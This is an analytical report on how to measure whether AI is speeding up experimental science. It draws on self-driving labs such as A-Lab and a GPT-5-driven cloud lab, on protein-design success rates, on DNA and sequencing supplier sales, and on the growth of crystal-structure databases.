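A laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments a year and needs 100 for each result gets 10 results. If AI halves the number needed, the laboratory could get 20 results from 1,000 experiments, or 10 from 500. Its research is twice as productive in both cases, but the number of experiments has stayed flat or halved. That number would rise only if researchers responded to the higher productivity by starting many more projects, or if robots made each experiment quicker.

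### A-Lab: attempts, compounds and discoveries

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues introduced A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). They reported that it had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. The numbers and the word "novel" have since been changed.

The targets came from a database of computed crystals. For each one, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders and loaded them into four furnaces, each with room for eight samples. After hours of heating, other robots ground up the products and placed them in an X-ray diffractometer. A crystal scatters X-rays into a characteristic pattern of peaks, and software compared each pattern with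 those of known and predicted compounds. If the target made up half of the sample or less, an algorithm used the reactions A-Lab had already observed to suggest a better recipe.

At A-Lab, people loaded the containers, refilled the powders, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with faults. Heating the samples took far longer than any of the computing. The lab's four furnaces could process 32 samples a day if each fired one full load, and the lab averaged 21. A faster AI model would hardly have changed that rate, though it might have chosen better recipes.

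In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the 41 compounds, plus two that A-Lab's builders had made with some manual work. They admired the robotics but concluded that none of the 43 was new. They argued that in many cases known compounds explained the X-ray pattern better than the target did. The software had searched for evidence of the target without seriously testing the alternatives.

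Leeman and colleagues' other main objection was that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew. In the computed crystals, each element has its own positions in a regular arrangement. In a real sample, two metals may instead be scattered at random over the same positions. If the metals have similar numbers of electrons, the two cases are hard to distinguish with X-rays.

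Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, who built A-Lab, replied in a 2026 *Author Correction* that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They dropped one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. They then reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 successes and leaving four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the reanalysis. The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and notes that researchers had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

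The critics were therefore largely right about novelty. But the reanalysis supports most of the original claims that A-Lab made the materials it was trying to make, partly because its definition of success allows for disorder. There are now four possible counts for the same 17 days of experiments.

| What one counts | Number | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes tried | 353 | 21 |
| Recipes that produced their target | about 106 | 6 |
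| Different target compounds made | 36 | 2 |
| Compounds shown to be new to science | 0 | 0 |

The self-driving loop accounts for only six of the 36 successes, which came after the algorithm had learned from A-Lab's own failures. The other 30 came from the first recipes, which relied on published research. Someone tracking new materials in 2023 would have recorded 41 and waited more than two years for the correction.

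*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that every study state whether it reports a design, a synthesised material, a measured property or a confirmed claim. Another of its examples is Rainbow, a set of four robotic modules that made 3,648 batches of nanocrystals while searching for the best light emission at six target energies. All these batches served a single optimisation study, so adding them to A-Lab's 353 recipes would produce a total with no clear meaning.

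### Six rounds, 480 plates or 150,000 measurements

In a newer case with much larger numbers, OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, a robotic laboratory that customers control through software, at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients, the robots tested them on a fluorescent protein, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

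Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of testing over six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They give the total as 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates in one place, and as 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, with almost 150,000 measurements, in another. Their figures for the six rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses the 36,000 figure. There are about four times as many measurements as mixtures because the robots tested each mixture in four wells. The project could be counted as six experiments or almost 150,000, depending on whether the unit is a round or a measurement.

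The Ginkgo laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures in six months, or about 200 a day, nearly ten times A-Lab's rate. The difference is due more to the chemistry than to AI, because each Ginkgo mixture was a 20-microlitre droplet that shared an incubator with hundreds of others, while each A-Lab recipe took up space in a furnace.

Cost per run is just as hard to determine. The ingredients of the previous record recipe cost $1,676 per litre, so a droplet contained about three cents' worth. That excludes plates, robots, staff and computing, and Smith and colleagues don't give a cost per experiment that includes them.

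At first, the scatter between wells containing the same mixture exceeded 40% of their average on some plates. Staff changed several of the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the typical scatter fell to 17%. With four wells per mixture, two mixtures had to differ by about 69% to stand out from noise when the scatter was 40%, but by only about 29% when it was 17%. To gain as much by repetition alone, the laboratory would have needed more than five times as many wells. A count of experiments would include those extra wells, but it would miss the same gain when it came from better solutions.

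The best mixture produced protein at $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to GPT-5. Before results jumped in the fourth round, people had improved the DNA and the cell extract. They also gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions against crediting AI alone, and OpenAI says people had to oversee protocol improvements and the handling of ingredients.

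The number of plates used per month also doubled during the project, from 242 in about four months for the first three rounds to 238 in two months for the last three. This could simply mean that the team had finished setting up. If Ginkgo published such figures every year for all its customers, they would be a good early indicator.

### Success per experiment

If AI improves the choice of experiments more than it increases their number, one might track the share that succeed. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, released by OpenAI in November 2026, provides an example. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose the candidates, which the company Onava made and tested. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*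 (2026), a Chinese news report.

The same report compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. Success depends heavily on the target, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-6.2 is worse at the task. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 18 of the 35 successes for one target and 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the others. If Onava tested the same number of designs for each target, the success rates ranged from less than 2% to 28%. Dropping the hardest target or adding another easy one would change the average as much as a new generation of models might.

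The type of task matters even more. In a second test, the models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Of 182 new sequences, 128 (70%) still bound. Modifying something that already works is much easier than starting from scratch, so a company could raise its reported success rate sixfold by switching to easier tasks.

For a fixed set of targets, the success rate could reveal a fairly large improvement. If a later model designed another 322 proteins for the same five targets, about 53 would have to succeed, roughly 50% more than before, to distinguish the improvement from chance. Detecting a smaller improvement would require more tests. Binding is also only the first requirement. As oaoage points out, later tests must establish whether a protein binds anything else, stays stable, has the desired biological effect and is safe.

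A higher success rate, like a higher acceleration factor, reduces the number of experiments needed for the same result, so counts can fall even as science speeds up. At a 10.9% success rate, a laboratory must test about 320 designs to get 35 binders. At 19%, it would need to test only 184, and so would order DNA for fewer designs.

### What scattered announcements can tell

The closest thing to a census of self-driving laboratories is a count of papers. Adesiji and colleagues searched a large database for the term "self-driving lab" and found 111 studies, only about 40% of which tried to measure the laboratory's performance. Funding announcements are easier to find than experimental records, but they don't measure how many compounds a laboratory has made. For example, O'Shei (2026) reports in *Warp Sciences bets robotics can onshore drug discovery* that Warp Sciences started up with $215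 million to build an automated chemistry laboratory in California.

O'Shei also mentions a cause of growth that has little to do with AI. Since the BIOSECURE Act, American biotechnology companies have been under pressure to move chemical synthesis from overseas suppliers to the United States, where higher labour costs make robots more attractive. Trade policy could therefore increase the number of automated experiments there, even as manual ones disappear abroad.

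The published cases show that robots can run tens of thousands of small biological experiments in half a year, with software choosing the conditions, and can heat hundreds of powder samples in furnaces in under three weeks. These figures are lower bounds on what is possible. They can't show a change in trend, because a trend requires repeated measurements of the same thing, and each announcement covers a different laboratory, task and unit.

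Announced speeds can rise as the field grows even if no laboratory gets faster, because laboratories announce their results selectively. Suppose self-driving laboratories average 100 runs a day with a standard deviation of 30, none of them ever improves, and only the fastest each year issues a press release. With 10 laboratories, the announced figure would be about 146. With 100, it would be about 175, a 20% rise caused only by the opening of more laboratories. Operators also seldom announce failed campaigns, which biases the record in the same direction.

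A fixed group of laboratories could avoid much of this by publishing the same few numbers every year, whether good or bad: attempts, completed runs, hours without human help, and the cost of reaching a target in a standard task. The last figure would matter most, because it falls both when experiments become cheaper and when fewer are needed. The detection rule would need several years of such reports before it could be used to identify a change. Until then, these laboratories' purchases may be more informative than their announcements, because every run uses up reagents, plastic or DNA that they have to buy.

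## Purchases of DNA, reagents and contract research

Laboratories often buy supplies for an experiment a year or more before they publish the result, so if AI leads researchers to run more experiments, their suppliers should see sales rise early. Several suppliers are listed companies, which must publish their sales every quarter. Twist Bioscience (2026), which makes DNA to order, released its January to March figures on 4 May, about five weeks after the quarter ended. Illumina (2026), which makes DNA sequencing machines, took about as long to report on the quarter that ended in June.

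But sales measure money, not experiments:

sales = experiments × supplies per experiment × price

AI could change either of the first two terms, and competition or tariffs could change the price. A company can also grow by taking customers from a rival, with no change in the total amount of research.

### Synthetic DNA

Customers send Twist a DNA sequence as text, and Twist builds the molecule on a silicon chip. A company that designs antibodies with AI may generate thousands or millions of sequences, but it can test only those it has as physical DNA. Unusually, Twist publishes an estimate of its revenue from such work. *Twist CEO sees potential for triple-digit AI order growth* (Buntz, 2026) reports that revenue from AI drug discovery rose by 175% to about $59.1 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, out of $459.4 million in total. Twist expects about $100 million from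 AI customers in the next fiscal year.

These figures imply that AI customers brought in about $21 million the year before, when Twist's total revenue was about $377 million. AI customers therefore account for nearly half of the company's growth in fiscal 2026. Revenue from other customers grew by about 13%.

Total revenue alone shows no clear acceleration, though. Twist Bioscience reported that its revenue grew by 28% in fiscal 2024, from $245.1 million to $313.0 million. Revenue then grew by about 20% in fiscal 2025 and 22% in fiscal 2026.

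### How large a rise in gene shipments would stand out

Twist also publishes the number of genes it ships, which removes the effect of price. Its quarterly releases, such as Twist Bioscience (2024), and the yearly totals in a Japanese Benzinga news report, *twist bioscienceの第4四半期の収益と第1四半期の見通しは期待*, together cover the eleven quarters up to June 2025. Shipments rose from 134,000 genes in the first of these quarters to 237,000 in the last.

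To remove trend and season, one can fit steady percentage growth to these quarters, with a separate level for each quarter of the year. The fit gives growth of 20% a year, with a typical scatter of 4% around it. It estimates five numbers from eleven observations, so the multiplier t in the detection rule is 2.45. The square root in the rule rises to about 1.4, because each season has at most three past observations and the new quarters lie beyond the end of the data. On the logarithmic scale, the margin is

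2.45 × 0.0404 × 1.4 ≈ 0.14

which means that a quarter must exceed the forecast by about 15% to stand out. The margin for July to September is slightly wider, about 17%, because that season has only two past observations.

| Quarter | Forecast from trend | Threshold | Genes shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 243,000 | 278,000 | 271,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 272,000 | 313,000 | 300,000 |
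| April–June 2026 | 297,000 | 341,000 | 369,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 296,000 | 346,000 | about 360,000 |

Shipments from April to June clearly passed the threshold, and would also have passed the stricter one of about 362,000 that allows for checking four quarters instead of one. The result for July to September, the last quarter, is less certain. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Twist Bioscience (TWST) Stock Price, News & Analysis* gives a total of about 1.3 million genes for the year, which leaves 360,000 for that quarter. Because the total is rounded, the true figure could be from 310,000 to 410,000.

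A gradual speed-up would take much longer to detect. If growth had risen from 20% to 30% a year in mid-2025, shipments would have been only 8% above the old trend a year later. They would take about two and a half years to pass the threshold, which rises as the forecast extends beyond the data.

Twist's shipments did depart from their trend, but perhaps because of only a few customers, since a single order can be large enough to look like a trend. From April to June, Twist had 7% more customers than a year earlier, while the number of genes per customer was about 46% higher, according to Pulse 2.0's *Twist Bioscience*. In the previous fiscal year, orders from AI discovery customers had risen by more than $25 million, including the largest single purchase order in Twist's history, according to the call transcript in Intrinsic Alpha's *Twist Bioscience Corporation*.

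Revenue per gene also varies. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, shipments rose by 23%, but sales of DNA and proteins rose by only 6%. Those sales include other products, so the price of a gene can't be calculated from the difference, but the count can clearly jump without a similar jump in spending. In *Twist Bioscience Corporation* (2026), a transcript of the company's August call, executives say Twist has cut its manufacturing costs by 60% in three years and its turnaround time by about 73%. Cheaper and faster DNA would attract more orders even if nobody used AI.

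Twist Bioscience's count of genes shipped also leaves out those it makes for "data characterization", a service in which it turns the DNA into proteins, tests them and sends the customer the measurements. In the last quarter of 2025, it made more than 50,000 genes for this service, in addition to the 271,000 it shipped. If it had made few such genes in earlier years, including them would have taken the total past the threshold two quarters sooner. As more customers buy data instead of DNA, the number of genes shipped will increasingly understate the number of experiments.

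### What the AI orders are for

Twist's sales by type of customer support the idea that AI is behind much of the rise. In April to June 2026, sales to drug developers rose 49% from a year earlier, while sales to diagnostics companies rose 15% and sales to industrial customers fell 7%. Chief executive Emily Leproust said on the August call that a year earlier only a handful of organisations had used AI as their first screen for antibodies. By August, large drug companies, small biotechnology firms and major technology companies were all doing so.

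Even if AI caused these orders, it may not have sped up the research. Researchers have traditionally found antibodies by immunising animals or searching large mixed collections, and neither requires a separate synthetic gene for every candidate at the start. A company that switches to AI design does need those genes, so its DNA purchases rise even if it starts the same number of projects and finishes them no sooner.

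Some customers are also buying data to build AI models rather than to find a particular drug. In September, for example, Twist Bioscience (2026) announced that it would supply antibody measurements for TuneLab, a set of AI models run by the drug company Eli Lilly. Such an order is an investment in AI, much like a purchase of computer chips, so it shows that the buyer expects AI to speed up drug research but isn't evidence that AI has already done so.

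Separate figures for these two uses would help, because orders from companies that return with a new round of designs for the same disease would be better evidence of faster research than one large order for training data. Leproust said that repeat customers are contributing to growth, but Twist doesn't publish their share.

### Sequencing supplies

Illumina sells DNA sequencing machines and the chemicals they use. Its headline revenue growth seems to have accelerated sharply. Revenue was flat year over year in the third quarter of 2025 (Illumina, 2025), then grew by 4.8% in the first quarter of 2026 (Illumina, 2026) and by 9.5% in the second.

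About two percentage points of that 9.5% came from buying another company, and almost one point from exchange rates. Illumina calculates that growth was 8.1% excluding both effects and China, which has put the company on a list of "unreliable entities".

Most of the remaining growth has little to do with research. Clinical customers, such as companies that test cancer patients' blood for traces of a tumour, buy about 65% of the sequencing supplies. Outside China, sales of supplies to clinical customers rose by 15%, while sales to research and applied customers fell by 7%, according to The Motley Fool's *Illumina (ILMN) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

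The amount of DNA read by Illumina's larger connected machines grew by more than 30% in a year, while its sales of supplies grew by 5%. If those machines are typical, customers paid about a fifth less for each unit of sequence. Much of this fall in price comes from a new machine, the NovaSeq X, which accounts for 83% of the volume but 59% of the revenue. These shares imply that Illumina receives about 30% as much revenue from a unit of sequence on the NovaSeq X as from one on its older machines.

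A laboratory could therefore spend 7% less and still read more DNA. Illumina doesn't publish a growth rate for research volume, but it says clinical volume grew much faster than the 30% average, so research volume must have grown more slowly than average. It is unclear whether Illumina's research customers ran more or fewer experiments in 2026.

Machine sales can give an earlier signal than sales of supplies, because clinical customers typically take at least six to nine months to bring a new machine into normal use. Illumina's sales of sequencing machines were 31% higher in the second quarter than a year before. But its largest clinical customers placed many of the orders, so the sales of supplies that follow will reflect medical testing more than discovery.

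AI has had little visible effect on Illumina's sales so far. The company is building the Billion Cell Atlas, a dataset on how cells respond to genetic changes, partly to train AI models. By July it had delivered data on 300 million cells and had six drug companies as partners. Quarterly revenue from the category of services that includes the atlas rose by about $19 million. Even if the atlas caused the whole increase, it would account for only 1.6% of Illumina's revenue that quarter.

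### General suppliers and contract laboratories

Thermo Fisher and Danaher sell a much wider range of laboratory goods, which makes their totals steadier but less sensitive. Thermo Fisher's yearly revenue exceeds $40 billion. All of Twist's AI revenue would add less than 0.15% to that, far too little to distinguish from the effect of exchange rates. Both companies also supply drug factories and hospitals, so their sales can rise because doctors prescribe more of an existing medicine. Danaher owns Integrated DNA Technologies, which competes with Twist, so a customer switching to Twist would noticeably raise Twist's shipments but barely change Danaher's much larger total.

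Contract research companies carry out experiments for others, so their revenue measures research activity more directly. Charles River, for example, runs many of the animal safety studies that drug developers need before testing a drug in people. Its new orders are a better early sign than its revenue, which it records as the work proceeds. A common measure is the book-to-bill ratio, which divides new orders, minus cancellations, by revenue in the same period. A ratio above 1 means the company is taking on work faster than it completes it. By Little's law, the backlog of unfinished work can also grow because studies take longer, even if orders arrive at the same rate.

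AI could also reduce Charles River's business. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal tests for some drugs in favour of methods that include computer models of toxicity. If such models worked well, drugs could reach trials sooner while the number of animal studies fell.

WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company, does chemistry for drug developers around the world and also manufactures drug ingredients, so its sales can rise because a finished drug sells well. American pressure to move such work out of China could also shift orders from WuXi to its competitors without changing the amount of research. Adding up the revenue of companies in several countries would avoid part of this problem if they all reported research and manufacturing separately.

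### Budgets, finance and stockpiles

Universities depend on public grants, and the possibility of a cut can lead a laboratory to postpone a purchase. In 2025 the US administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, by about 40%. Illumina blamed "funding uncertainty" for the fall in its research sales, and in July its chief executive thought it was too early to call a recovery. Yet in the same quarter, Twist's sales to academic and government customers were 32% higher than a year earlier, because several large American customers had returned. Neither company's sales alone are a good guide to academic research.

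Small biotechnology companies depend on investors, who may fund a company because it uses AI. The company then spends some of the money on DNA, so purchases can rise before AI has made anyone more productive. This rise would be an effect of AI on finance, and it would disappear if investors lost interest. Comparing AI companies with others that had raised similar amounts would show whether the AI companies buy more supplies for the same money.

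Tariffs affect both the price and the timing of purchases, and Illumina lists them, along with related lawsuits and possible refunds, among the risks to its business. Customers who expect prices to rise may buy early. If every laboratory bought one extra month of supplies just before a tariff took effect, sales would be a third higher than normal in that quarter and a third lower in the next. That swing is more than twice as large as the rise needed to stand out in Twist's shipments. Suppliers stockpile too. Illumina's inventory grew by 12% in the first half of 2026 as it secured components for the following quarters. It is therefore safer to average at least two quarters before concluding that demand has changed.

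### Public sequence data

The US National Center for Biotechnology Information runs the Sequence Read Archive, which stores raw output from sequencing machines. Journals often require scientists to deposit their data there or in a partner archive before publication. Deposits therefore cover much of the academic research that is hard to see in Illumina's total, but few routine medical tests or private company experiments.

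The archive shows changes later than sales do. Many scientists deposit data only when they are writing a paper, and they can ask the archive to keep the data private until a later date, so a study may become public long after the laboratory bought its supplies. Counts by experiment date will be too low for recent years until the remaining studies are released, while a single large project can cause a sudden peak in counts by release date.

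The number of DNA letters deposited should grow quickly even without AI, because sequencing keeps getting cheaper. Output on Illumina's larger machines has been rising 30% a year, and at that rate the archive's yearly intake would double in less than three years. The number of separate studies is a better guide to research activity, though scientists can split one project into several studies. Neither measure captures what researchers discover by using AI on old data, since that requires no new deposit.

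### When better experiments mean fewer purchases

Purchases, like counts of experiments, can fall when AI helps scientists to choose better experiments. Whether they do depends on how many extra results people want once each one becomes cheaper. Suppose AI reduces the number of experiments per result by a factor k, supplies are the only cost, and each 1% fall in the cost of a result leads to about e% more results. Then:

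results grow by a factor of k^e

purchases change by a factor of k^(e − 1)

Suppose AI halves the experiments needed for each result, so k = 2. If e is 0.5, results rise by 41% and purchases fall by 29%. If e is 1.5, results nearly triple and purchases rise by 41%. Salaries and equipment also cost money, so halving the experiments would reduce the cost of a result by less than half, and purchases would be more likely to fall.

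A budget cut would also reduce purchases, but laboratories would then start fewer projects and produce fewer results. If AI were instead making some experiments unnecessary, purchases per project would fall while the number of projects held steady or grew, and at least as many candidates would reach the next stage. Distinguishing the two requires a count of projects, which suppliers don't publish, and an allowance for the delay between an order and its result.

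The rise in genes per Twist customer suggests that AI has so far led to more testing than it has replaced, at least among the largest buyers. But if some of those buyers are collecting training data, their orders could fall once models trained on that data are good enough to replace many of the measurements. Twist's shipments would then drop just as AI began to make drug discovery more productive.

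## New crystals and materials

Supplier sales show that laboratories are running experiments, but not whether the experiments produced anything. Chemists who make a new compound often publish its crystal structure, the repeating arrangement of its atoms. Databases have collected these structures for decades, so there is an unusually good record of this kind of result.

In claims about AI and new materials, people often mix up three counts: crystals that a computer has predicted, crystals that somebody has made and measured, and materials that people use in products. The number of predicted crystals can grow by millions without any laboratory work.

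### Predicted crystals

In November 2023, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues reported in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* that GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. They started from 48,000 known stable crystals and called the result "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". GNoME's neural networks pick out promising candidates, and a slower physics calculation estimates the energy of each.

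A compound is "stable", in the technical sense used here, if no mixture of other substances with the same elements in the same proportions has a lower energy. Suppose the pure elements A and B have an energy of zero, and their only known compound, AB, has an energy of −1.0 per atom. A mixture of A and AB, three quarters of whose atoms are A, has an energy of −0.5 per atom. A predicted compound A₃B at −0.6 would be stable, while one at −0.4 should break down into A and AB.

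The lowest energies available at each composition form a boundary called the convex hull, and any new prediction can lower it. If the software later proposes A₂B at −0.95, a mixture of A and A₂B with the same overall composition as A₃B reaches −0.71, so A₃B at −0.6 no longer counts as stable. GNoME's 2.2 million structures were below the boundary that existed before the project, and about 380,000 remained on the final one. The count of discoveries is therefore almost six times larger when measured against the earlier boundary. Neither count depends on whether anyone knows how to make the crystals.

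In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) called the method an exciting advance but found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) summarise their objections. Many of the proposals were known compounds with a small amount of another element swapped in. Some were ordered versions of compounds whose atoms are actually disordered, which was also the main problem with A-Lab's claims of novelty. Others combined so many elements that chemists found them implausible.

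Nguyen and colleagues then compared the formulas of 5,000 structures that Google DeepMind had released with 81,531 chemical formulas first reported since 1980 in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of crystals such as ceramics, metals and minerals. None matched, perhaps partly because GNoME was used to search for unknown compounds. But 96.4% of the structures also had a combination of elements not found in any compound in the comparison. One contains dysprosium, holmium, aluminium, osmium, palladium and platinum. Google DeepMind hasn't fully described how it chose the 5,000, so the rest of the collection may be less unusual.

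Making crystals takes much longer than predicting them. A-Lab's robots made 36 of their target compounds in 17 days. At that rate, one such laboratory would need almost 500 years to make the 380,000 predicted crystals, assuming all of them can exist. Another tenfold increase in predictions would mostly add to the backlog of crystals to make, though better predictions could help chemists decide what to try first.

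### Crystals that chemists have made

The steadiest count of crystals that exist comes from the Cambridge Structural Database (CSD), which the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC) runs. The database covers organic molecules, including many drugs, and compounds that combine organic molecules with metals. Every structure in it comes from an experiment, according to CCDC's *The Changing Face of Chemistry 2022-23*.

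CCDC's *CSD Publication Year Statistics* (2026) lists the number of crystal structures published each year. The number more than doubled from 20,098 in 2000 to 42,467 in 2010, then rose to 61,172 in 2019 and 64,116 in 2020. Growth then stopped, with 60,934 structures in 2021, 60,952 in 2022, 60,892 in 2023 and 61,927 in 2024.

From 2019 to 2024 the average was 61,666, with a standard deviation of about 1,260. For six observations the multiplier t is 2.57, so the detection rule gives

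2.57 × 1,260 × 1.08 ≈ 3,500

A one-year rise of about 6% in the number of structures added to the Cambridge Structural Database (CSD), to roughly 65,200, would stand out. By comparison, Twist's quarterly gene shipments had to exceed their forecast by 15%. Most of the noise in the CSD figures comes from 2020, when the pandemic closed many laboratories and chemists may have used the time to write up old measurements. Without that year, a rise of just over 2% would be enough.

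No year through 2024 passed the threshold. The count for 2025 was incomplete on 1 January 2026 because CCDC was still adding structures published in 2025. It stood at 58,600, an apparent drop of 5%. The January editions from 2022 to 2025 show how much such a first count usually grows.

| Year of publication | First count, on the following 1 January | Count one year later | Growth in that year | Count in the January 2026 edition |
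|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 53,280 | 58,723 | 10% | 60,934 |
| 2022 | 51,637 | 59,406 | 15% | 60,952 |
| 2023 | 54,071 | 59,784 | 11% | 60,892 |
| 2024 | 54,457 | 61,927 | 14% | 61,927 |
| 2025 | 58,600 | not yet available | not yet available | 58,600 |

The first count for 2025 was a record, 7.6% above the first count for 2024. The four earlier first counts average about 53,400, with a standard deviation of 1,250. With only four observations, t rises to 3.18, and the first count for 2025 is above the resulting threshold of about 57,800.

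There are several reasons to doubt that this reflects a surge in chemistry. One is that on 1 January 2025 the database already held 2,567 structures with a publication year of 2025, probably from papers that journals had posted online early. In the three previous years, the equivalent number was between 1,096 and 1,443. Without the roughly 1,300 extra structures, the count for 2025 would have been just below the threshold. The first counts may also have been rising slowly for years. Fitting a trend to them raises the threshold to about 63,000, because there are only four points.

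CCDC may have become faster at adding structures, perhaps because it introduced a new data format in May 2025 (CCDC, *2025 CSD Releases*, 2025). It may also be collecting from more sources. The number of journals and other sources in the database grew by 24% during 2024, after hardly changing the year before (CCDC, *CSD Entries*, 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions).

These summaries also count distinct compounds. Chemists often measure the same compound more than once, so this count is closer to what most people mean by new crystals. The database gained 68,538 structures in 2025, 6.5% more than in 2024, and 56,147 compounds, only 3.7% more.

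The surge did not continue in 2026 either. CCDC added 21,282 structures in February, 14,029 in May and 16,180 in September, according to CCDC's *What's New?* (2026). The August 2025 release added 20,370. These releases lag behind the January statistics, so the two can't be combined in one series without making the database appear to shrink. The statistics for 1 January 2026 give a total of 1,431,347 structures, but the May 2026 release contains only 1,410,034.

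The January 2027 edition should settle much of this. The first counts for two of the four previous years later grew by at least 11.3%, and if the count for 2025 does the same, it will pass 65,200. If CCDC merely worked faster, fewer structures are left to add, and the count will grow by less than usual.

Even a confirmed rise might have little to do with AI. CCDC mentions the growing popularity of electron diffraction, an alternative to X-rays that works on much smaller crystals. Chemists can also deposit structures without writing a paper. IUCr's *CSD Communications expanding access to crystallographic data* puts these deposits at around 5,000 a year, or about 8% of the total. If a campaign doubled this number by persuading chemists to deposit old, unpublished structures, the CSD would pass its threshold without any new experiments.

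A flat count would not rule out progress either, because some structures take much more work than others. The average structure published in 2000 had 74 atoms, and the average for 2025 is 87. But changes in reporting can also affect this average. CCDC presumably changed how it counts atoms between the 2024 and 2025 editions, because the average for structures published in 1965 rose from 19 atoms to 28 while the number of structures for that year stayed at 656.

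### Two less steady databases

GNoME predicts inorganic crystals, most of which belong in the ICSD rather than the CSD. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, updates the ICSD about twice a year. Its *ICSD News* (2026) and earlier announcements give seven totals, from 281,626 structures in April 2023 to 335,032 in April 2026. The database grew by about 17,400 structures in the first year, 19,900 in the second and 16,100 in the third.

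That is no sign of acceleration, but the ICSD could only reveal a large one. The first five half-yearly increases average about 9,240, with a standard deviation of 1,530, partly because FIZ Karlsruhe doesn't publish its updates at exact six-month intervals. The next increase was 22% below that average, and it would have had to be 50% above it to stand out.

The total also includes predictions. FIZ Karlsruhe began adding theoretical structures from published papers in 2016 and now has more than 35,000, according to its *A reason to celebrate* (2026). *The quest for new materials* (2025) reports more than 30,000 theoretical structures out of about 307,000, which was the database's total in October 2024. If both counts of theoretical structures are close to exact, such structures made up nearly a fifth of the growth since then. Many papers about AI-designed crystals could therefore raise the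 ICSD total even if nobody made any of the crystals.

Hayashi, Seko and Tanaka claim in their section of *AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025) that the growth of the ICSD has slowed. The trend looks even worse in *Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction* (Park and Walsh, 2026), which dates each known inorganic composition by its earliest report and finds that the number of new ones dropped sharply in the 2020s. In one of its tests, 807 compositions dated from after 2015 and only 249 from after 2020.

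Park and Walsh blame incomplete databases, not a slowdown in chemistry. Their main dataset includes only compositions that appear in both the ICSD and the Materials Project, a database of computed properties that originally took most of its structures from the ICSD. They found 2,091 compositions of two or three elements that are in the ICSD but missing from the Materials Project. Chemists reported one of these, an alloy of ytterbium and gold, in 1966, and it was still missing in June 2026.

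Their explanation is convincing for their dataset, but it doesn't prove that chemists are finding new inorganic compounds as fast as before. The ICSD's totals can't prove it either, because a structure added in 2025 may come from a paper published many years earlier. A yearly table like CCDC's, limited to experimental structures and with old editions preserved, would be a much better test.

The Crystallography Open Database (COD) is free to use and updated daily, so it should be the earliest indicator of the three. But it has fewer checks on submissions than the ICSD and includes some predicted structures, according to *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025). *Crystallography Open Database* (2026), from STFC, the British research council that hosts a copy, lists 12,826 new entries in 2018 and 47,047 in 2019. The CSD has only 5% more structures published in 2019 than in 2018,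 so the COD probably imported a large batch of existing structures.

The page gives a total of 8,030 for 2025, but its monthly figures add up to 9,876. The total apparently omits January and February, whose combined figures exactly equal the difference. Even the corrected total is 44% below that of 2020, while the CSD declined far less over the same period.

The COD's monthly figures can be just as misleading. The database gained 2,375 entries in March 2026, more than twice as many as in March 2025, but its main server in Lithuania had broken down in December and regular updates didn't resume until March. From December to April, it gained only 9% more entries than in the same five months a year earlier.

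### Do breakthroughs show up?

A database might be too slow or too broad to show even a major discovery. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 167,500 ICSD structures published up to 2015. They described each crystal with a list of numbers about its atoms and their neighbours, linked the crystals with the most similar lists, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into families. Then they looked at when each family gained its members.

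The share of new entries that started a new family fell from 40.2% in the 1930s to 2.6% in the 2010s. Much of this decline follows from the method, not from chemists running out of new kinds of crystal. Each family has one first member and often hundreds of later ones, so first members become rarer as the collection grows. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this effect by randomly shuffling the publication years 200 times. From the 1980s to the 2000s, chemists started new families about ten times as often as in the shuffled histories.

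The figure for the 2010s is probably too low as well. The algorithm excluded groups of fewer than four crystals, so a family that began in 2014 may not have had time to reach that size. If AI helped chemists find a new kind of crystal today, the same method might miss it until other laboratories had made several related crystals.

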